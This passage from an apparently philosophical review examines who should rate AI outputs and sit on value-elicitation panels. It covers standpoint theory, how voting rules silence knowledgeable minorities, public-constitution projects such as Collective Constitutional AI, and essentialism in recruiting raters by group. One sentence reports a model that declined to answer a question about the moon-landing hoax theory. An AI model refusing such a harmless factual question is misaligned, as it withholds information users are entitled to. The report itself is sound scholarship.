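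The advantage applies only to certain subjects. A standpoint on racism gives a rater no special authority on drug doses, and perhaps none on homophobia. Likewise, in the toxicity experiment by Goyal and colleagues, raters from one minority group could not stand in for raters from another.

Philosophers often illustrate the theory with cases from science. González Barman and colleagues describe how primatologists once emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the role of females. The bias became apparent only after more women entered the field. They had learned from their own position in society to notice both sides of male dominance.

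Feminist empiricism supports a similar conclusion with a weaker premise. It can explain much of the same pattern by differences in evidence alone, without claiming that reflection and resistance give people special abilities. For example, a person whom strangers insult every week has seen more insults than someone who is rarely insulted. According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues that, given how the world is, any empiricist should accept much of what standpoint theorists say.

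If the only difference between raters is evidence, as the empiricist view holds, a developer could supply it by explaining the phrase in the rating instructions. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which raters judged possible hate speech differently after learning the author's probable race or language variety, so some of the missing information does seem easy to provide. But somebody has to know that a phrase needs explaining, and coded insults change as moderators catch up with them. So even on the empiricist view, a developer would need knowledgeable people to write the instructions and keep them up to date.

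### A knowledgeable minority can lose every vote

Recruiting knowledgeable raters has little effect if the aggregation rule discards their judgements. Suppose 20% of a pool recognises a coded insult, the other 80% sees nothing wrong, and five randomly chosen raters vote by majority. The panel flags the comment only if at least three of the five recognise it:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{5-k} \approx 0.06$$

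The panel therefore misses the insult about 94% of the time. Doubling the share of the pool who recognise it to 40% raises the chance of flagging it to 32%. Enlarging the panel without changing the pool lowers the chance. With 25 raters and 20% recognition, a majority would flag the comment less than once in 2,000 tries.

A developer could instead flag a comment when fewer raters object, but this would also flag more harmless comments. In the last column below, each rater is assumed to object to 5% of harmless comments.

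| Objections needed (of 5) | Insult flagged, 20% recognise it | Insult flagged, 40% recognise it | Harmless comment flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 92% | 23% |
| 2 | 26% | 66% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 32% | 0.1% |

A developer can partly make up for having few knowledgeable raters by requiring fewer objections to flag a comment, but this flags more harmless comments. If 20% of the pool is knowledgeable, flagging a comment after one objection catches about two-thirds of the insults. Requiring two objections catches about the same share if 40% of the pool is knowledgeable, and it flags only a tenth as many harmless comments. This assumes that the additional knowledgeable raters don't also object to more harmless comments, which a developer would have to check.

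In RLHF, the knowledgeable minority's influence depends on what the other raters prefer. Suppose one of two chatbot replies contains the coded insult, and the 20% of raters who recognise it all choose the other reply. If the remaining 80% choose at random, the clean reply gets 60% of the votes and the higher reward. But if the insulting reply is also funnier, and 70% of the raters who miss the insult prefer it, the clean reply gets only $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 44\%$ and training favours the insult. If 40% of raters recognised the insult, the clean reply would get 58% and win.

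Fazelpour and Fleisher call this kind of loss "perspectival homogenization". It occurs when some part of an AI system's design, evaluation or alignment excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without justification. Majority voting can exclude a minority's judgement completely, while averaging only reduces its influence. Recruiting from too narrow a pool can cause the same problem before any rating begins. The definition covers only relevant disagreement because Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority opinion should be preserved.

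They give four reasons for valuing disagreement. Diverse backgrounds bring more information and better discussion, marginalised standpoints can bring knowledge that others lack, and open disagreement pushes people to find and test reasons. The fourth is that disagreement provides what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own judgement is. A developer who learns that raters often disagreed about a certain type of comment should be less confident in a classifier trained on their labels. Raters don't have to talk to each other for this benefit. The developer only has to keep their individual ratings instead of just the winning label.

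A single objection remains weak evidence, though. Suppose 5% of comments contain a coded insult that 20% of raters recognise. With the same false-alarm rate as in the table, a comment to which exactly one of five raters objects has about a 10% chance of containing the insult. That is double the starting rate, but it means about nine in ten such objections would be mistaken. Asking the rater to explain would help separate correct objections from mistaken ones, and would do far less harm than removing every comment that attracts one objection.

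Fleisig and colleagues observe that developers can also confuse two senses of "bias". A rater whose scores are far from the average is statistically biased if the developer treats that average as the truth. But that rater may understand a comment better than the others do, and the average may reflect the majority's prejudice.

### Evidence for an advantage

To test whether one group of raters knows more than another, researchers need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from those raters. Differences in the groups' ratings don't establish that one knows more.

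Zeerak Waseem's 2016 study of hate speech on Twitter, which Fazelpour and Fleisher cite, comes closer to the theory than studies of demographic groups, because it compared crowd workers with feminist and anti-racist activists. The activists were less likely to label posts as hate speech, and classifiers trained on their labels performed better. The activists may have known more, or they may have applied a more consistent standard, which is easier for a classifier to learn.

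A more direct test could mix phrases whose coded meaning is documented, perhaps by the people who coined them, with similar but harmless phrases. Researchers would count how many coded insults each rater caught and how many harmless phrases they wrongly flagged. To separate the effect of standpoint from that of group membership, they would need to compare group members who have taken part in activism or organised discussion with members who haven't, and also include outsiders who have taken part. Even if the result were clear, it would apply only to what the phrases mean, and people could still disagree about which ones a platform should remove.

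### Who gets into the room?

Members of a marginalised group may tend to know more about the prejudice they face, but the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò warns against concluding that everyone should defer to whichever members happen to be present. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he accepts the central ideas of standpoint theory but criticises this way of acting on them. People usually get into influential discussions through education, money or connections, so the members who are present may have lived very differently from those who are absent. Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people what they need to know to end it.

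Rater pools have similar filters. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey had degrees, and the 21-country study of offensiveness required raters to have good English. If a pool has a quota for a group, only members who pass these filters can fill it. Recruiting through advocacy groups, as Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest, may add another filter, since people who lead such organisations can be atypical of their communities.

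Táíwò's objection is strong against treating a few raters' judgements as the view of their group, but weaker against recruiting those raters at all. A graduate who works on a crowdwork platform may still recognise an insult that the rest of the pool misses, even if she can't say how it affects someone in prison. How far she can speak for other members of her group is a question about representation rather than knowledge.

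### Applying these ideas to RLHF

González Barman and colleagues combine several of these arguments in a case for more varied RLHF raters, drawing on three ideas from the philosophy of science. In discussing social cognition, they argue that the quality of knowledge depends on how a community organises its work. They use "pluralistic triangulation" for comparing different viewpoints to reveal the blind spots of each. The third idea, positionality, is that people's social position shapes what they notice.

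González Barman and colleagues say their argument applies even if language models produce plausible text without any concern for truth, as some critics believe, because it is about the people who give the feedback. Developers use RLHF to make a model answer as a knowledgeable person would, so it matters whether the feedback is well informed.

They also suggest that developers stop asking each rater to be balanced. Some could openly judge as liberals and others as conservatives, and their opposing judgments would together make the model balanced. Ordinary RLHF may not produce that result. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rank three answers to a political question. Each side puts its own answer first, a balanced answer second and the opposing answer last. In every pairwise comparison, half the raters prefer each answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same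 reward and training does not favour the balanced one.

Scores would preserve more information than rankings. If each side gives its own answer 5, the balanced answer 4 and the opposing answer 1, the balanced answer wins with an average of 4, while the other two average 3. González Barman and colleagues call for new feedback formats and for reward models that preserve conflicting views. Their proposal depends on those changes, because a more varied pool alone could leave a standard reward model with opposing preferences that cancel out.

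González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that diversity might reduce accuracy if the new raters know less about a subject. As a possible warning sign, they cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They only suggest that a wider range of raters might have caused the drop, and the figures don't show that it did. A developer can avoid much of the problem by matching raters to tasks, with mathematicians checking proofs and a broader pool judging tone.

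A fully varied pool would include people with sexist and racist views. González Barman and colleagues draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who describes one form of objectivity as taking a balanced position across a range of values, but lets people exclude extreme positions, such as racist ones, from that range. They therefore say that sexist and racist values should not guide the instructions raters receive, and they propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for setting the limits. They are less definite about whether to exclude raters who hold such views, and they admit that people disagree about how to interpret the declaration. The declaration would rule out an instruction to reward racial contempt, but it is much less helpful for judging an ambiguous joke about immigrants.

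Knowledge can be a reason to consult even some people whose values a developer rejects, because a person who uses a coded insult knows what it means. Recognising an insult is different from objecting to it, but a question such as "Is this comment acceptable?" tests both at once. A developer could instead ask one set of raters what the comment means to its intended audience, and let people working within the agreed ethical limits decide whether to allow it.

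## Who should sit on panels that write rules for AI, and for whom do they speak?

Even when we know what a coded insult means, someone still has to set a rule on whether a chatbot may repeat it. Value-elicitation panels give members of the public a part in that choice. The political case for these panels is that people should have a say in the rules that affect them, whether or not their input improves the rules.

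*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike a principle may still accept it if the process that produced it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

A rule for a popular chatbot affects users in most countries, as well as people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord asks it for legal advice. They can't all sit on a panel, so a few people have to stand in for the rest. Parliaments already make rules for the public, but laws rarely cover choices as specific as whether a chatbot should give its opinion of a politician. Without a panel, the company's staff will make those choices alone. Critics can still object that nobody elected the thousand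 or so people a company recruits.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains Claude with AI feedback based on written principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write an alternative. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 adults and matched them to the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the panel by race because PureSpectrum's demographic data didn't include it.

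Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with family or friends in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues added this filter because pilots without it had attracted more spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT would not pass the filter, and the 58% already excludes about two in five Americans. The panel resembled the public on four group categories but not in its interest in AI.

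Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 survived moderation. Polis then sorted the participants into two clusters by how they had voted, without using their group categories. To choose the winning statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the clusters' rates of agreement:

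$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. If 95% of the larger cluster and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. The rule therefore gives a large dissenting cluster nearly a veto.

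It doesn't protect small minorities in the same way. The smaller cluster had 386 members, though the published cluster sizes are not exact, since they add up to 1,094, more than the number of participants. If 20 of those 386 rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.95 and pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is accurate for any minority too small to form its own cluster.

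After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, the researchers had 75 principles. About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models scored about the same on maths and general knowledge. When asked about the theory that NASA faked the moon landings, the public's model explained why the theory is wrong, while the other model declined to answer.

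Changes in the model are harder to trace to a particular principle. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows specific principles in its constitution.

The choice of panel may also have affected whose concerns were left out. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public's constitution has none, although the researchers' example statements included one saying that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. If Anthropic had released the model worldwide, its rules would have applied to people abroad who had no vote on them.

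### Discussion groups, rating projects and a survey

In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues didn't try to match a population. They held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to learn about each group's priorities and concerns. Fazelpour and Fleisher consider this use of structured discussion promising. Participants could explain a concern and hear other people's reasons, which Polis users could do only through one-line statements. Such discussions can reveal a problem that a survey would miss, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many people in the country share the concern.

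Other projects asked people to rate outputs rather than write rules, so their participants were more like a pool of raters than a panel asked about its values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate their replies. Only 473 of them belonged to samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, which were drawn from the United States and the United Kingdom. Almost all of the comparisons (99%) were in English.

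Those counts come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a larger dataset called Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Of these, 2,215 formed samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The raters made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

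Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. The polling company YouGov matched participants to each national population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for travel advice, and chose among four replies. The researchers had selected three to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama, Meta's language model.

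People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred, but 21 existing models all leaned towards secular values and self-expression in English. The models' replies matched only 41% of participants' preference scores. That figure may overstate the gap between models and people, because the main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply, where an existing model had already written what the participant wanted.

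Even a panel that perfectly matched the world's population could choose only from the replies it was offered. In the survey, a model wrote four replies independently, as developers usually have it do, and in 60–80% of cases none expressed traditional or survival values (survival values put economic and physical security first). Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model to write four replies with diverse values in a single response increased the share of sets containing a reply expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%.

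### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of consulting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and wrote criteria for a good reply.

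A language model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the rankings pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time, so 80% is good but less impressive than it sounds. An average can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If one participant in ten agreed only half the time, the others would need to agree 83% of the time to produce the same average. OpenAI also warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

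The biggest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. The public's role was advisory, and OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others, and rejecting others on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

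One reason for keeping that control was that participants judged one prompt at a time, so they could not easily see risks that arise only at scale, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

| Project | Participants | Selection and main limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
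| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Matched on four categories, excluding race; recent interest in AI required | A constitution and a model trained on it |
| STELA | Four underrepresented US groups | Recruited by community | An account of each group's concerns |
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 473 in balanced US and UK samples; mostly English | A dataset of ratings |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in 5 countries | 2,215 in balanced samples; hired through a labelling platform | A dataset of comparisons |
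| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 people in 5 countries | Matched to national populations | A comparison of people's and models' values |
| OpenAI's consultation | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Varied backgrounds; had to read English | Some changes to the Model Spec |

### What can one person represent?

A panel that looks like the public doesn't necessarily speak for it. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguishes three things that a person might represent: interests, opinions and social perspectives. Interests are what matters to people's prospects and goals. Opinions are the values and priorities behind their judgements about what should happen. A social perspective is the experience and knowledge that people gain from their position in society, which gives them questions and starting points but doesn't determine their conclusions.

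Two blind people might have different opinions about whether a chatbot should discuss religion. They might also have different interests if one sells screen-reading software and the other buys it. But both probably know how frustrating it is when a chatbot answers with a picture of a table. On Young's account, either of them could bring that perspective to a panel without being able to speak for blind people's opinions.

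A developer should therefore run a large survey to learn the public's opinions, but to learn how a rule would work for people in a certain position, it needs some of those people in the discussion. Their exact share of the panel matters less. Young's idea of perspective is close to the situated knowledge in standpoint theory, but she uses it to argue about who should be present in democratic decisions.

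In an article in 1999, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge asked whether Black people should represent Black people and women represent women. Her answer was a "contingent yes". Descriptive representation, in which members of a group represent that group, has costs, but she thinks it is worth them under certain conditions:

- The group has reason to mistrust outsiders, so its members communicate more openly with one of their own.
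- The group's interests are uncrystallised, meaning that people haven't yet worked out or debated what they want on an issue.
- People have historically treated the group as unfit to govern, and seeing members in office helps to change that.
- Past discrimination has made the institution less legitimate in the group's eyes.

The condition about uncrystallised interests fits AI especially well. Few people had a settled view on how a chatbot should talk to a grieving teenager until chatbots began doing it. An election candidate's manifesto can't cover issues that nobody has foreseen, so voters may have to use shared experience to predict how the candidate will react. Members of an AI panel face unforeseen questions too.

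However, the benefits for trust and new thinking depend on people talking to each other. STELA's format could provide these benefits, but a panel whose members only rank replies at home mostly can't. The benefits for status and legitimacy require the public to know who took part, but participants in online studies are usually anonymous.

Mansbridge warns that choosing representatives by lot may produce less skilled ones, although she thinks the loss of skill is small when organisers can choose from many capable members of a group. She also warns that people may watch a representative less closely when that person resembles them, and that choosing representatives for their resemblance to a group can encourage essentialism, the belief that all members of the group share some essential trait. Her argument was about legislatures, where voters can remove someone who represents them badly. AI panels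 have no such check, so sharing a background with a member gives people less assurance than it would in a parliament.

### When a group is 2% of the population

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a seat but often leaves small groups out. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the chance that a random panel of $n$ people has no member of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a group that is 2% of the population, this chance is about 13% with a panel of 100 ($0.98^{100}$) and about 45% with a panel of 40. If there were ten such groups, a panel of 40 would on average miss four or five.

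Even when the group has a member on the panel, it may have only one. The chance of exactly one is about 27% with 100 seats and 36% with 40. The other panelists may then treat that person as speaking for the whole group, whether or not she wants to. If the group is split 60 to 40 on a rule, there is a 40% chance that she holds the less common view, which the panel may mistake for the group's.

Having three members of the group on the panel helps mainly because both views would be present 72% of the time, so the rest of the panel would see that the group's members disagree. It helps less with identifying the majority view, since two or more of the three would still hold the minority view 35% of the time. A random panel would need more than 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least three members of the group.

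Mansbridge also distinguishes voting from discussion. When a panel votes on conflicting interests, each group needs seats in proportion to its size. In a discussion, one member per group could in theory be enough, since one person can raise a point that everyone else has missed. In practice, she argues, disadvantaged groups often need more than one member so that they can develop ideas together, feel confident enough to speak, take part in several discussions at once and show the range of views within the group.

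Organisers can guarantee that a group is present on a panel by reserving seats for it, but only if they thought to list that group. One reserved seat still leaves a single person to speak for the whole group, but reserving three seats for each of ten groups would fill three-quarters of a 40-person panel.

Over-sampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population and then reducing the weight of each of their votes. Suppose a panel of 100 includes ten people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If each of their votes counts as 0.2 and everyone else's as about 1.09, the group has 2% of the total vote. The panel's overall estimate is then about as precise as one from 93 equally weighted people, a small loss of precision in exchange for hearing from ten members of the group rather than two. The weights apply only to votes, so in a discussion the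 group still has ten people's worth of speaking time.

Over-sampling small groups also helps large surveys, for the same reason that DIVE recruited equal numbers from each group. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and estimates for that group would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points.

### Should every group have the same weight?

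Once a panel has enough members from each group, the organisers must decide how much each group's votes count. Suppose a panel is considering a rule that would let a chatbot imitate the dialect of a group that makes up 2% of the population. In that group, 10% support the rule, compared with 55% of everyone else.

| Weighting | Support for the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 54% | Passes |
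| Equal weight for both groups | 32.5% | Fails |
| Six times the vote for each affected person | About 50% | Almost tied |

Proportional weighting treats every person as having the same stake, which is reasonable for a rule about how long answers should be but less so for the dialect rule, which most people will barely notice. Proportional weighting also requires the organisers to define the population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raise a similar problem for models whose answers match the distribution of opinion in a population. They ask which population a general system like ChatGPT should match, and warn that such a model would give common opinions more often even when they are harmful.

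Equal weighting gives each group, rather than each person, an equal say. This protects small groups, but the result depends on how the organisers divide people up. If they split the other 98% into northerners and southerners with the same views, support for the dialect rule rises to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Splitting them into nine such groups would raise it above 50%.

Giving extra weight to the people most affected follows most directly from the claim that people deserve a say because a rule affects them. But someone has to judge how strongly each group is affected, and that judgement can decide the outcome. In the example, the rule fails if each member of the affected group has slightly more than six votes and passes if each has five. The right weights would also vary from rule to rule, and groups would have a reason to exaggerate how much a rule affects them. A defensible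 compromise is to over-sample the people most affected, hear their reasons, and publish their vote separately from the population's. The developer would then have to publicly justify overruling them.

### What consensus leaves out

Huang and colleagues found that opinion on most statements in the voting behind the public constitution was fairly one-sided, and suggested that public participation might transcend partisan divides. One reason voters agreed is that many of the statements were vague. Almost anyone can agree, for example, that an AI should be "as helpful to the user as possible". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it.

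The selection rule also removed most of what people disagreed about. One statement said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another said it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because the clusters did not agree on them. The finished constitution therefore gives no guidance on a conflict that the panel clearly cared about. It also doesn't rank its principles for cases where they clash, such as when a concise answer can't reflect all sides of an issue. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model, so its earlier training and its developer's other choices will settle them by default.

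Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise methods such as group-aware consensus for dissolving disagreement. Group-aware consensus was designed to avoid the tyranny of the majority, but it doesn't give participants with opposing views a proper chance to discuss them. Researchers who use it learn that two clusters of participants disagree, but not why.

There is still a good argument for consensus when a developer sets one default for everyone, because rules that both clusters accept are less likely to feel imposed. Discussion has its own risks, since confident speakers can dominate it and organisers can't easily run it with thousands of people. The criticism of consensus is strongest where omitting a topic has consequences. For example, a chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion, and if the constitution leaves the topic out, someone else decides how.

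OpenAI's consultation had a similar limit because it concentrated on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults based on different value systems. A panel could help by recording its disagreements, the reasons on each side, and how many people held each view.

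## Does choosing raters by group treat the group as having an essence?

A developer who reserves panel seats for blind people, or recruits 25 Black women to rate images, has to decide who counts as a member of the group. Some critics object that this essentialises the group, that is, treats its members as sharing a fixed nature that explains how they think. Mansbridge listed the same danger among the disadvantages of descriptive representation.

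People use "essentialism" for at least three different claims. The metaphysical claim is that a group has a defining nature. The psychological claim is that people tend to believe groups have such natures, whether or not they do. The political claim is that talk about a group exaggerates its unity. A developer who rejects the first claim can still face the problems the other two describe.

### What groups are, and what people believe about them

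Few researchers who recruit raters by race or gender would claim that these groups have a defining nature in the way that gold does, with 79 protons in every atom. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, a review of psychological research, notes that racial categories have no biological reality and that people vary as much within them as between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* makes the related argument that even if women's and men's brains differed in a way that affected map reading, the difference in skill would not be immutable, because people improve with practice. Likewise, someone can regard sex as biological without thinking that it determines how a person will rate a joke.

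Many people do believe in essences, though. Gelman defines psychological essentialism as the intuitive belief that certain categories have an underlying reality beyond appearances. People usually assume this essence exists without being able to say what it is. In one test, children hear about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and are asked whether it would rather have carrots or a banana. By the age of four or five, they tend to choose carrots. Adults make similar assumptions about people. Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed, wrongly, that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races.

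People in different places essentialise different social groups. In a study that Gelman describes, children's belief in racial essences increased with age in the United States but decreased with age in Israel. A category that seems an obvious way to sort raters in one country may therefore seem arbitrary in another.

Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000), in *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, collected ratings of 40 social categories on nine elements of essentialism. The elements formed two independent dimensions. The first was how much people saw a category as a natural kind, like a species, and the second was how much they saw it as a coherent entity whose members share a core.

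Treating a group as fixed is therefore a separate mistake from treating it as uniform, and a developer can make one without the other. A developer who knows that people aren't born Republican might still assume that Republicans all judge alike. Gelman points out that people essentialise age groups such as adolescents, even though people move out of these groups as they get older.

### Four things that can go wrong

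The political theorist Anne Phillips is more concerned with how people talk about groups in politics and policy. In *What's wrong with essentialism?* (2010), she distinguishes four meanings of "essentialism". The right-hand column below applies each meaning to rating.

| Meaning | Phillips's example | What it could look like with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing a characteristic to everyone in a category | "(All) women are caring" | Expecting every woman to be strict about insults |
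| Attributing it to the category itself, as if it were natural | A woman is caring because she is a woman, not because society expects it of her | Giving a rater's gender as the full explanation of her score |
| Treating a collectivity as one political actor | "The working class" | Announcing what disabled people want from a chatbot |
| Policing who belongs | You aren't really working class if you like opera | Discarding a Black rater's scores because other Black raters disagree |

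Phillips considers policing the most clearly wrong of the four forms of essentialism. The other three are often matters of degree, because nobody can analyse a society without generalising. She agrees with the philosopher Uma Narayan that people who oppose essentialism can still generalise, but must check whether each generalisation is accurate and what political use or risk it carries.

Generalisations about gender often fail the first check. Phillips cites a review by the psychologist Janet Hyde, in which 78% of gender differences were close to zero or small. The larger ones were in areas such as throwing and physical aggression, which have little to do with rating chatbot replies.

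### The charge as an argument

Critics seldom set out the charge against recruiting by group in full. One version runs as follows:

1. Developers recruit raters from a group because they expect its members to judge differently from other people.
2. Members would judge differently only if they shared something that made them do so.
3. Something that all members share, and that determines how they judge, is an essence.
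4. Recruiting from a group therefore treats it as having an essence.

The first premise is true of many projects but not all. A developer might include a group because its members deserve a say, without expecting their answers to be unusual. Pollsters also fill regional quotas without any theory about the nature of people from each region.

The larger problem is that the second and third premises use "share" in different senses. Suppose a town recruits night-shift workers to advise on a noise rule, expecting them to object to daytime roadworks more than other residents do. It will probably be right, even though some of them sleep through anything, some work nights only in summer, and any of them can leave the group by changing jobs. An average difference requires only that some circumstance, here sleeping during the day, is more common in the group. The third premise requires a property that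 every member has and that fixes their judgement, so the argument fails, at least against recruitment itself.

Race and gender differ importantly from shift work because many people already essentialise them. A more modest charge is that sorting raters by race or gender encourages people to believe in racial or gender essences. Evidence can count for or against this psychological claim.

The most relevant experiments concern generic sentences, such as "Boys like blue", which attribute something to a group without saying how many members it applies to. In an experiment in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism* (2012), researchers led parents to hold essentialist beliefs about an invented group. The parents then used more generic sentences when they discussed the group with their children. The paper concludes that such sentences help to pass essentialist beliefs from parents to children.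 *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015) argues, partly on the basis of this research, that people learn from others to essentialise race, religion and nationality, rather than being born to do so.

Later evidence makes the effect of generic sentences less certain. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, using generic sentences about either biological or cultural properties. The children always concluded that the properties were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while older children attributed them to either upbringing or an essence, depending on the property. Generic language may lead people to expect a reason for a pattern without making them think the reason is inborn.

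These experiments suggest that a developer who publishes a group difference should say what might have caused it, because readers may otherwise assume a cause. None of the experiments tested whether a column headed "race" in a dataset affects what engineers believe.

### Recruiting by category

A recruitment category can simply be a way to find people. A developer who wants raters with experience of sexist abuse might recruit more women because that experience is more common among them. The developer doesn't need to believe anything about what women are like to do this, and can stop using the category if they find a better way to reach those raters.

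What a developer tells raters may affect their answers. Phillips describes an experiment from Hyde's review in which mixed groups of men and women took the same maths test. Men did better than women in the group told that the test was thought to have a gender bias, and the sexes did about equally well in the group told it was neutral. Researchers have had mixed success in replicating such effects. Even so, a developer who tells raters that they are there to give "the woman's perspective" risks getting their idea of what women are supposed to say. The developer can just as easily ask them for their own judgement.

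### Assuming that members have special insight

Recruiting raters by group becomes harder to defend when a developer assumes that each member has a standpoint, the understanding that people gain by reflecting together on a group's situation. Fazelpour and Fleisher object that equating standpoints with demographic attributes wrongly treats every member as an expert on the causes and effects of the group's oppression in every area of life. They also object that it gives developers false confidence that they have included the relevant knowledge.

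That confidence could be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a group's members have the standpoint that a hate-speech task needs, compared with 5% of other people. Recruiting from the group is clearly worthwhile, but the knowledgeable minority can still be outvoted, as in the earlier example of coded insults. If five members of the group judge each comment, those with the standpoint will be a majority only 16% of the time. The developer could still truthfully report that every rater came from the affected group.

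Standpoint theorists can answer the charge of essentialism with the achievement thesis, which Fazelpour and Fleisher say avoids any "essentialist baggage". This answers the metaphysical claim, because a standpoint that members of a group can lack and outsiders can acquire isn't an essence of the group.

A recruitment platform, however, can show a developer who ticked "Black" and "woman", but not who has achieved a standpoint. Developers therefore still use group membership as a proxy. Fazelpour and Fleisher themselves describe social identities, broadly defined to include professional backgrounds, as a useful proxy for perspectives. Accepting the achievement thesis therefore need not change how a developer recruits.

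Asking candidates about relevant experience would help. Suppose a short questionnaire passes 80% of people who have the standpoint and 20% of those who don't. With the same starting shares as before, a group member who passes has a 63% chance of having the standpoint, and an outsider who passes has a 17% chance. A developer with only this questionnaire therefore still has a reason to consider group membership. If a much better test passed 95% of people with the standpoint and 2% of those without it, the chances would be 95% for a group member and 71% for an outsider. Group membership adds less information as the developer gets better at measuring the knowledge itself.

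A test for standpoint also creates the risk that the developer will use agreement with activists as the pass mark, and so reject a Black woman who understands the issues but reaches different conclusions. Rejecting her would imply that she doesn't really have the perspective of her own group, which is close to the policing that Phillips condemns. Testing whether candidates know what a coded phrase means avoids this better than testing whether they think a platform should remove it.

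### Storing the category

After recruitment, the developer has to decide what to record. They might record that a person chose "Asian" from a list of six options in March, which is a fact about the person's answer. Later researchers treat that answer like an essence when they assume it is a permanent property of the person and relevant to everything the person rates.

Phillips discusses the anthropologist Gerd Baumann's study of Southall in London. Politicians, officials and many residents divided the population into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. But many older people identified more with a region such as Punjab or with a particular Caribbean island, while some younger people were developing an "Asian" identity that cut across the three religions. These people could have accurately picked one of the five standard options on a form, but their answers would have missed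 the identities that mattered most to them. Baumann didn't think researchers could simply dismiss the standard categories, because categories become part of social life once people use them to define themselves.

Which part of someone's identity matters may also depend on the task. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. The workers then highlighted passages, tagged them with parts of their identity such as gender or class, and explained how these had shaped their view. The researchers found that a worker might stress gender when judging the job advertisement but ethnicity or class when judging the beauty advertisement. They argue that attaching one fixed demographic profile to all of a person's ratings hides this variation and risks essentialising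 the person.

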